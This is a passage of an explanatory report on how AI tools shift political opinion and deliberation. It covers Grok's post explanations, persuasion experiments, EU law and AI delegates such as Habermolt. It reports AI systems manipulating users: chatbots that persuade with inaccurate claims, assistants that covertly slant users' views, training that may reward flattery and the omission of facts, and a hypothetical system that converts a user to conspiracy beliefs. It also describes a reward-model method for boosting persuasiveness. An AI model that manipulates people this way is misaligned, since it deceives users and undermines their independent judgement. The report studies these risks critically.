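The last column relates the model to the removal test for influence. Without the AI, the final average in this network is the average of everyone's starting opinion, so each of the 80,000 users determines one 80,000th of it. With the AI and a stubbornness of 0.3, all the users together determine 68% of the average and the AI's neutral point determines 32%. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes their mind. Users still have equal influence, but they all lose some of it to whoever sets the neutral point.

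### Simulations on real networks

Real networks are less equal than this, and real edits don't follow a straight line. The team therefore ran simulations on samples of connections from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter sample had 81,306 users and about 1.77 million connections. They modeled the AI transformation with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits on each topic.

The researchers simulated users' opinions and behaviour on real networks. Each user had a set probability, usually 40%, of starting on the favourable side, and began at a position near 0.75 or 0.25. Users' stubbornness varied slightly around an average, which was 0.3 in the main runs. A fixed share of users, chosen at random, had the AI edit every post and always published the result, while the others never used it. Each simulation ran for 100 rounds and was repeated 20 times.

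As the share of adopters rose, average opinion on abortion became more favourable, in line with Gemma's bias. Across topics, a larger editing bias generally went with a larger difference in the final average. When 60% of users were adopters, the shift was greatest if the two sides started out nearly equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one.

The shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This ratio can be large simply because the one-off bias is small. If editing moved the average post by 0.01, a ratio of 8.9 would move average opinion by 0.09. The ratio is also the highest from many combinations of settings. In the simple formula, a ratio that high would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning people give at least nine times as much weight to what they read as to their own starting opinion. This seems unlikely for abortion, where many people's views rest on religion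 or personal experience.

In another version of the model, users were less likely to use the AI when they held strong opinions, and became less stubborn when their neighbours disagreed with them. The average opinion still moved in the direction of the AI's bias. It moved further when strong opinions discouraged AI use more, and less far when disagreement reduced stubbornness more. Both results are the opposite of what one would expect from the simpler model, so predictions about a real platform would depend heavily on how its users behave.

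In the simulations on the Twitter and Google Plus networks, the average opinion settled even when individual opinions did not. Looking only at the average could therefore miss people who keep changing their minds.

The simulations have no timescale, so a round might represent a day or a year, and few people post about gun control in every round. The model also leaves out news, advertising and in-person conversations with friends, all of which would compete with the AI's influence. Experiments on assisted writing suggest that people adopt some of a model's slant, but nobody has measured how an editing bias spreads through a real network.

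### One instruction in "Explain this post"

In the third part of the study, Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature. X publishes the feature's instructions, so the team could give them to Grok through the developer's public interface and then change them. They used 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion, each from a different account. Grok explained each post five times, making three one-sentence claims each time, for a total of 1,170. Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

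When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported the same side and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, more than half of the claims agreed with it and only 4% disagreed. The researchers call the gap in agreement the support bias:

support bias = P(anti-abortion claim, given an anti-abortion post) − P(pro-choice claim, given a pro-choice post)

The gap between the two sides in how often Grok endorsed a post was an estimated 0.24, with a 95% credible interval from 0.09 to 0.38. The opposition bias, the same gap for how often Grok contradicted a post, was 0.04. Grok's slant therefore came mainly from endorsing one side's posts more often. A reader who sees only a few explanations would find this hard to notice.

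X gives Grok four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The researchers removed them one at a time and repeated the test. The guideline on giving relevant context made claims more neutral, and the one on scientific evidence made them less neutral. Only one guideline had a clearly lopsided effect: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." Including it raised the support bias by 0.20 and the opposition bias by 0.05. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant.

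The University of Oxford's press release *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) attributes the imbalance to the guideline's words about mainstream narratives. The test can't isolate the effect of those words, because the team removed the whole guideline. Its use of "based", internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of others' approval, may also have contributed. The study doesn't establish why the guideline favours one side, but Grok may treat support for abortion rights as the mainstream view that it should challenge.

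Comparing the same posts with and without the guideline supports this finding more strongly than the 0.24 figure alone does. Posts on one side might contain more factual claims that Grok could confirm, and GPT-5.4 might label one side's arguments more readily than the other's. Either problem could create a support bias by itself, but would be less likely to cause a large shift when only the guideline changed. One of the five examples of an anti-abortion claim in the judge's instructions appeared twice, which is a minor flaw.

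The audit covers one topic, and all the posts date from 2016. The version of Grok that X users see may behave differently from the one the team recreated. The team also did not check whether Grok's claims were true. Equal support for both sides is a reasonable test of even-handedness but not of accuracy, since an accurate explanation may favor one side.

The audit measured what Grok wrote, not whether it changed anyone's opinion, because no readers took part. It shows that a platform can redirect an explanation tool by editing one line of its instructions. X may not have intended this effect, and it amounts to manipulation only if the explanations mislead readers. Publishing the instructions at least allowed outsiders to find the cause. X could also have people on each side rate Grok's explanations, as they already do for Community Notes.

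### What EU law requires

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law is unlikely to prevent harm from these biases. They examine the AI Act, which regulates AI systems, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services. They wrongly describe the AI Act as not yet in force. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. FPF (2026) notes that it did not change the AI Act's general application date.

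The Omnibus did delay the duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The list includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, so even a tool built to sway voters would have no high-risk duties until then. Tsirtsis and colleagues think the editing and explanation tools fall outside the list because influencing votes is not their stated purpose. They add that the Act might apply if research showed that the tools affect how people vote. But the list defines these systems by their intended purpose, so proof of an effect would probably not be enough.

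The transparency duties already apply, but they do little to inform people who read AI-edited posts. Providers must tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This covers an author who clicks a button to improve a post, but the European Commission says it does not cover someone who receives AI output from another person. Organisations that use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Individuals writing in a personal capacity are exempt from this disclosure duty, and it does not apply to a platform that only hosts their posts.

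X's position is different when Grok explains a post, because X is then running the AI system, not just hosting someone else's text. An explanation of a post about abortion could count as informing the public on a matter of public interest. Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that platforms might have to disclose AI use in specific cases like this. But a user who asks Grok for an explanation already knows that an AI wrote it, and a label would not tell them that one of X's instructions to Grok favours a side.

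Another duty, which may be more relevant to editing, requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. It has an exception for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the meaning. SAIG reports that the Omnibus delayed this duty to 2 December 2026. The editing experiment suggests that some tools would not qualify for the exception, since they reversed the meaning of many posts. It is less clear whether a small shift in emphasis counts as substantial. If the duty applied, readers with a detection tool could discover that AI had edited a post, but not which way the edit had shifted its meaning.

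The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether the documentation must cover a model's tendency to shift people's opinions, and doubt that this tendency would count as a systemic risk.

The DSA seems more promising because it requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that courts would count slanted edits as a systemic risk, partly because the edits may not be false or misleading. But their own summary of the law lists effects on civic discourse separately, and a tool could distort public debate without stating anything false. It therefore seems plausible that the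 DSA requires X to test its explanations for political imbalance, though no court has confirmed this.

X's record shows that a legal duty may not be enough. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok create sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the DSA's rules on systemic risk should have helped prevent this, and treats the Commission's investigation as a critical test of how the law works in practice. The case isn't about political opinions, but if enforcement fails against sexualised images of children, it is unlikely to succeed against a slight slant in explanations of posts about abortion.

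The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026 because the chatbot can search the web, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. The designation brings ChatGPT under the DSA's stricter rules for very large services. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to elections.

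Enforcement has been slow and contested. A December 2026 report by inSüdthüringen, a German news site, counts 20 cases in which the Commission provisionally found a breach of the DSA, but fines against only three companies. One was X, which was fined €120 million, partly over its blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support.

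The DSA also gives approved researchers a right to access platform data to study systemic risks. Researchers could begin to test whether Grok's explanations change opinions if they had records of which users saw them and what those users posted afterwards. A stronger test would have X show randomly chosen users explanations written without the disputed guideline, then survey them and users who saw the usual explanations some weeks later.

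## Chatbots that change the opinions of the people they consult

A chatbot that asks residents for their views on a plan can also change those views. Before a resident votes, it might explain the plan, answer questions, reply to an objection or suggest wording for a comment. The organisers would then be counting opinions that their own software had helped to form.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

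Even a tool that only finishes people's sentences can change their opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone, as a control group. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions either to praise social media or to criticise it. They could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

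People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of this, since the effect was largest among people who wrote quickly. But the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

The assistants also changed what people said they believed. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small by the usual standards, but a ten-point difference could decide a close consultation.

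Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. An organiser who asked residents whether a chatbot had been fair would therefore miss most of the problem. However, Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant and surveyed opinions in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether a milder slant would change opinions or how long the effect lasted.

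### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot that argues openly has a larger effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

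Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points compared with the control group, while models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Some techniques that persuasion researchers recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average, so a consultation chatbot could be persuasive without knowing anything about the resident. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which suggests that a chatbot would influence residents more than a leaflet would.

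Persuasive chatbots don't require a large budget either. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, then used it to pick from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the opinion change produced by a model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, roughly the effect of a much larger commercial model.

Accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and the model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of all claims accurate. But only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were rated accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions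 would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of including more information, not the reason the chatbots were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Removing every false claim from a council's chatbot would protect residents from errors, but might not reduce its influence on them.

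### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and was later revised. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was human. Three experiments covered ten UK policy positions, and the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

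| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters was measured within one experiment, while its other leads are based on pooled results from several. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results.

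The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to similar limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were poor judges of accuracy, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

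The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants about the policy positions, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. There was no detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two projects used different models and issues, but together they suggest that much of a chatbot's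 influence would remain in a vote held within weeks of the conversations, and little in one held a year later.

### From attitudes to group decisions

In these persuasion experiments, each person answered alone and no outcome depended on their combined answers. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) comes closer to a collective decision. It put people and AI agents into the same groups, varied the proportion of agents, and examined which description each group settled on. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group. They were more willing to adopt wording that resembled their own or was close to the group's average, so an agent might gain influence by keeping its wording near that average. These results may not carry over to choosing a policy that leaves some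 people worse off, because agreeing on a description is much easier.

Li and colleagues had people reflect with a chatbot before a group discussion, then surveyed them individually instead of holding a group vote. They also had trouble keeping groups intact, and only 1,173 of the 1,465 people they recruited ended up in a group whose members all finished. The Habermas Machine experiments produced a group text and recorded changes of opinion, but the system's developers had not trained it to argue for a side. A direct test would randomly assign whole groups to a persuasive chatbot, a neutral one or none, then compare the groups' decisions.

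A shift in average opinion may not change a decision, for example when it adds support to a plan that 80% of residents already favour. But in the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Changes that large could reverse many local votes.

Outside experiments, the main obstacle for a political chatbot is getting people to talk to it. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes research in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. But Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher not involved in such a study, told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to engage with these chatbots at all. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*,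 a report on experiments at Yale, also concludes that low engagement substantially limits their effect on voters.

This reassurance is weaker for consultations, because residents who open one have already agreed to take part. Camden's residents spent an average of 11 minutes on the first survey about social care, as long as many of the conversations in the experiments. But the effect could be smaller in a consultation because residents may know a lot about their own street, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Residents may also hear the other side from neighbours and campaign groups between the conversation and the vote. A council would presumably tell its chatbot to inform people rather than persuade them, and the persuasion experiments don't measure how much a chatbot with those instructions would change opinions.

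### Which preferences should count?

Suppose 100 residents are considering two plans, S and T, and may approve both, either or neither. At first, 60 approve S and 45 approve T. A chatbot then argues for T, and approval of T rises to 75 while approval of S stays at 60. S would win a vote held before the chatbot's argument, but T would win one held afterward. These counts don't measure whether the chatbot's arguments were good. Residents may have learned that T is cheaper, or they may have believed a false cost figure.

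A jump of this size is plausible. If all 30 new supporters came from the 55 people who had not approved T, 55% of that group changed their minds, slightly more than the 48% of opponents who changed sides in the 2026 experiments.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the same problem for an AI system that serves one person. Developers usually train such systems as if people's preferences were fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions and can change because of what the system does. Let R(θ, t) be the value that a person in state θ places on what happens at step t. Over n steps, the system's behaviour could be worth:

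- by initial preferences: R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₀, 1) + … + R(θ₀, n−1)
- by the preferences of each moment: R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₁, 1) + … + R(θₙ₋₁, n−1)
- by final preferences: R(θₙ, 0) + R(θₙ, 1) + … + R(θₙ, n−1)

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing them once would make him a believer who wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth 100. If showing him nothing is worth zero, the total from exposure is zero after two steps and positive after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Judging every step by his final preferences is worse still, because the converted Bob approves of even the first exposure, so converting him raises the total from the first step.

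Using initial preferences removes that reward for converting Bob but creates other problems. If Bob is a believer when the system starts, it will keep him a believer. In another example, Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preference would push him into that life and keep him there. A council that relies on residents' initial approval ignores anything they learn afterwards. Fishkin's Deliberative Polls rely on final opinions instead, but the case for doing so depends on the quality of the process that produced those opinions.

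Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One standard uses the preferences people would have developed without the system. A council could estimate these by having a randomly chosen group discuss S and T without the chatbot. But if the chatbot gave residents a better understanding than they could have reached by themselves, this standard would not count the improvement.

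The paper's most cautious proposal allows influence only if the person, in every state they could reach, would consider the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. The paper suggests that a similar model could apply to the changing preferences of a group. In the example, S would win without the chatbot and the residents initially prefer S to T, so T fails the test however good the arguments for it were. In a single vote between the same options, the test never allows a clear initial winner to be replaced, because no option ranks above it in the initial vote. This would protect residents from manipulation, but it would also prevent deliberation from changing the result.

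The choice of standard also affects how developers build these systems. If a council judged a chatbot by how many residents approved of the final plan, a supplier could raise that figure by having the chatbot promote whichever plan was easiest to sell. T's 75% would look like the result of a better consultation than S's 60%. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in RLHF, because raters judge a response only after it has had a chance to influence them. Training may therefore reward flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts, even if nobody intended it.

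### Do the proposed remedies work?

Presenting both sides is an obvious safeguard, but someone has to choose the arguments. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes selection rules that users can adjust and outsiders can check. In its example, a city asks whether to extend night buses to the outer districts. Residents have submitted five arguments in favour and four against, and the ballot has room for two from each side. The arguments on each side contain five distinct reasons. Picking arguments at random would show an average of 2.4 of these reasons. Picking the most popular arguments would show three, but would leave out the objection that the staff rosters would breach a rest agreement. Only two people endorsed that objection, though it could make the plan unworkable.

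Two sides with the same number of arguments may also differ in how persuasive they are. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in both sets of experiments, so a side whose two arguments contained 20 claims would probably do better than one whose two arguments contained five. Organisers could limit the number of claims and check them before residents see them. They could also make the chatbot write less and more slowly, which removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters in the 2026 study but lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100.

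*AI-Voyager* (2026) found another drawback in interviews with people who had used a chatbot to study proposed AI laws. In one mode, the chatbot set out different perspectives for them. Several liked this because it saved time and covered points they might have missed, but one warned that ready-made perspectives could "restrict thinking", and another said that working without them left more room to think.

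Recording opinions before and after the conversation at least shows whether they changed. In the example, a council that published both counts could not present T's 75 approvals as the residents' unprompted view. But asking people beforehand may make them more reluctant to change their minds, so Jakesch and colleagues instead asked participants after the task what they had believed before it. The assistants had shifted even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. To measure the effect of asking beforehand, an organiser could ask a random half of participants and compare their final answers with everyone else's. A comparison group that never used the chatbot would show how much of the change came from the chatbot rather than the rest of the consultation.

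A delayed follow-up tests whether new opinions last. If T's new support faded at the same rate as the average opinion did over ten months, only about four of the 30 converts would remain. T would fall back to 49 approvals and S would lead again. This is a rough illustration, since we can't tell from the average how many individuals changed back, but it shows that the outcome could depend on when approvals are counted.

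People forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and a false belief can last for years, so how long support lasts does not prove whether the arguments were good. Researchers learn more from a follow-up if they also ask whether people still remember and accept the reasons for their choice. Getting people to return is also difficult. About two-thirds of the participants in the 2026 policy experiments answered the later survey, but few people return to a Polis conversation.

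Separating the system that informs residents from the one that counts their votes reduces the incentive to manufacture approval, provided that the supplier of the first system gains nothing from a particular result. It also makes errors easier to find, because an auditor can check the count without judging the arguments. But it would not have prevented the slant that Jakesch and colleagues studied, since their writing assistants had no role in the survey that followed. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the companies behind the most persuasive models could tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Two separate systems would both have this weakness if they ran on the same company's model.

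A council could test the informing chatbot before residents use it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a normative benchmark, a standard for judging how language models influence users' views. Its survey questions cover topics such as a wealth tax, fines for not voting, and how freely people should be able to use chatbots. Such a test could detect a chatbot that moves opinion in an unacceptable direction, but only after people had agreed on which directions were acceptable.

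### CivicChats and the effect of challenging users

Some researchers worry more about chatbots that agree with everything than about chatbots that argue. A team from the University of Chicago and the Australian National University built a chatbot about US ballot measures, the policy questions that states put directly to voters. The team's paper, *CivicChats*, describes three modes. In one, the chatbot answers questions about a measure without favouring a side. In the argumentative mode, it gives strong arguments against the user's position, and in the reflective mode, it asks which values lie behind that position and what would change the user's mind. Users can record a yes, no or undecided position and update it as they go, which gives them a simple record of any change.

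A chatbot that argues against everyone's opinion could shift a group's total, even though it challenges both sides. If 60 of 100 people support a measure, 60 will hear the case against it and only 40 will hear the case for it. In the 2026 experiments, AI won over 48% of opponents. If equally good arguments on both sides persuaded people at that rate, the measure would lose 29 supporters and gain 19, and support would drop from 60 to about 50. Repeated challenges would keep moving opinion towards an even split. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the team tells CivicChats to avoid manipulative or leading language and to be open about disagreeing. CivicChats also doesn't count votes. A consultation that used the same design could avoid this shift by showing everyone the arguments for both sides.

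The team uses a second language model to check whole conversations against lists of desired behaviour, such as even-handedness when answering questions. These checks don't measure the chatbot's effect on voters, so the team has preregistered a study comparing the three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot. It will assess how well people understand a measure and its trade-offs, how confident they are in their decision, how well they justify it, and whether the results last for a month.

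These outcomes could help distinguish good persuasion from bad, which approval ratings can't do. If people changed their vote and could also explain the trade-offs better, that would be some evidence that they changed it for good reasons. The study is under way, according to the University of Chicago's article *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, and the team does not appear to have published any results as of early October 2026.

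*Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, a 2026 study with a similar format, gives some reason for caution. Participants argued against a chatbot on issues such as voting by mail, and researchers measured their attitudes to the other political side. The chatbot had immediate benefits when people argued for a view they already held, apparently because it showed them other perspectives. But the results depended on which side people argued and how long afterwards researchers measured their attitudes.

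Two experiments suggest that chatbots designed only to inform can help voters. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to a chatbot based on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures or to an ordinary digital guide. Chatbot users were better at answering in-depth questions. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, those who used an AI voter guide chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences.

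A closer match between people's policy preferences and their chosen candidate is a more demanding test than approval, but it has a weakness that Carroll and colleagues' analysis helps to explain. If the guide changed people's policy views, the match could improve without anyone choosing a candidate closer to the views they started with. Comparing each person's final choice with the preferences they recorded before using the guide would show whether this had happened.

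## AI delegates that deliberate while their users are absent: Habermolt

An AI delegate can read and decide on a person's behalf while they are at work or asleep, whereas a voter who consults a chatbot still reads its answers and makes the final choice. Delegates could give many more people a say in many more decisions, but only if they accurately represent people's views and continue to do so when those views change.

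### What makes a delegate faithful

A delegate could copy its user's writing style perfectly and still get them a worse result. It could also sound nothing like them and get exactly the result they would have got themselves. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, therefore judge a delegate by what the group ends up with. A delegate of person i is faithful if, for every member j of the group:

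E[uⱼ(result when i takes part)] = E[uⱼ(result when i's delegate takes part)]

Here uⱼ is the value that member j places on a result, and E is the average over random variation in how a discussion goes. The equality has to hold for every decision procedure in a chosen set, and the largest gap between its two sides measures how unfaithful the delegate is.

This definition ignores differences in wording that don't affect the result. It also lets a delegate pass easily when its user has little influence. If four people out of five favour a proposal, the fifth person's delegate can vote either way without changing the outcome. Requiring the equality to hold under many procedures reduces this problem, because a user's influence depends on the procedure. But the experiment used only one, the Habermas Machine.

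The team fine-tuned language models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on 1,332 group discussions from the Habermas Machine project. The delegates stood in for a person at only one step, writing the critique of the first group statement. They could read the person's opinion on that question and their opinions and critiques on other questions. The team tested the delegates on 462 people whose data they had left out of training.

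In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained delegate raised the same concern. The smaller one agreed with the group statement and praised its nuance, without mentioning the participant's concern.

The researchers replaced either one member's critique or everyone's with critiques written by delegates, had the machine write a new revised statement, and used another model to predict how much the people who had been replaced would agree with it. Untrained delegates lowered the predicted agreement significantly, while trained ones lowered it little or not at all. As a second check, a larger model, PaLM 2, compared the new statements with the originals. Even the small untrained model came within 13% of the best possible score when a delegate replaced only one person, but the gap grew to 30% when delegates replaced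 the whole group.

Jarrett and colleagues think the first gap was small because the machine tends to disregard unusual critiques. A poor delegate therefore did little damage by itself, but a person who wrote an unusual objection without a delegate would also have had little effect.

No participant judged the delegates' work. The team acknowledges that human endorsement would be the strongest test, and says it built the delegates to simulate group decisions, not to replace the people accountable for them. The work is older than its date suggests. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) lists it as a 2023 workshop paper, and the work uses language models from 2022 and 2023.

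### Predicting choices on policies

Jarrett and colleagues' delegates were always given the person's opinion on the question. A delegate that acts alone has to infer that opinion from other information. Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a model that predicts an individual's views from data about them.

Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis tests such predictions in a chapter written with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo and first published in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to choose between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices, about 33 each. The researchers trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation.

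The models were small or early ones from 2023 and 2024. LLaMA-2 did best, predicting 76.7% of choices correctly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70.4% and guessing would get 50%. The models usually did better than a rule that assumes left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They could also predict choices between two proposals by the same candidate, which that rule cannot. But even LLaMA-2 would misreport its user's preference on more than two choices in ten, and some models changed their answer in over 30% of cases when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

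Predictions about the whole group were more useful. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding predicted choices for some of the others raised this to about 75%. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, so a good estimate of public opinion doesn't show that any particular person's delegate represents them accurately.

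Delegates' errors don't cancel out when they affect one side more than the other. All six models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than those of people without a degree. Suppose 50 liberals all support a proposal and 50 conservatives all oppose it. If delegates are right about 80% of the liberals and 70% of the conservatives, they will record 55 votes in favour, 40 from liberals and 15 wrongly attributed to conservatives, so a tie becomes a 55–45 win. These accuracy figures are invented, but the study found a difference in the same direction.

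A delegate should represent someone better when it has more information about them. In Jarrett and colleagues' experiment, delegates that had read people's earlier opinions and critiques imitated those people's critiques much better than delegates that relied on demographic details. However, Gudiño-Rosero warns that people leave behind very different amounts of text and video. A delegate built from such records would represent a prolific writer better than someone who rarely posts.

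Politicians leave more public records than most citizens do. In another chapter, still under review, the thesis describes agents for Swiss members of parliament, built from their legislative records between 2003 and 2023. Agents for members of the same party deliberated with each other, and their statements often covered more of the views within the party than its official communications did, mainly for left-wing and centrist parties. This use avoids collecting private data, and the politicians can publicly dispute what their agents say, although ordinary users of a delegate would first have to notice its errors.

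### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website where agents deliberate on behalf of real people. By May 2026, its 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

A user first chats with an agent, which asks about their values and saves what it considers important in a plain text memory that the user can edit. The agent then runs at intervals the user has set, looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it thinks its memory is sufficient. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences without contacting the user. If the user instead sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them about the topic. People can also connect agents they run themselves on other language models.

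Agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation and propose a group statement if an important position seems to be missing. Each agent ranks the proposed statements, and the platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. But in Habermolt the agents write the statements, so the power to set the agenda is spread across them instead of belonging to one central model.

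The designers still have some influence through the instructions they give every agent. For example, agents must rank vague statements low, even if a user would prefer a broad declaration of principle. They must open each opinion with a clear claim, avoid words such as "however", and never present both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal on a topic, the agents should say so. These rules should prevent bland opinions, but they misrepresent people who are torn.

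Deliberations have no rounds and usually no end, so a new statement can arrive after most agents have submitted their rankings. The platform then inserts it at the median rank of each earlier ranking. If five agents have ranked four statements, the new one goes third in each ranking. It can't yet beat all four old statements head-to-head, because they share the ten places above it, so at least one of them must rank above it for at least three of the five agents.

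This is a cautious starting position, and agents can move the statement when they next run. Until they do, the statement counts as mediocre, whether everyone would have loved it or hated it. The platform's data contain exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which *Habermolt* reports as a sign that agents rarely revise their rankings. If agents don't revise them, statements proposed early have a lasting advantage, as they do in Polis.

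### Do the agents express their users' views?

The Habermolt team had no record of what users would have written themselves, so it measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were. It represented the meaning of each text as a vector and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

| How the opinion came about | Opinions | Average similarity |
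|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote it alone from memory | 766 | 0.745 |
| Agent run by the user outside the platform | 107 | 0.747 |
| Agent interviewed the user on the topic first | 33 | 0.649 |

In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The team suggests that the language model's default view replaces what the agent knows about its user. If so, the removal test would show that those users had very little influence, because replacing one of them with someone else would barely have changed the opinion. Replacing the model might have changed dozens of opinions.

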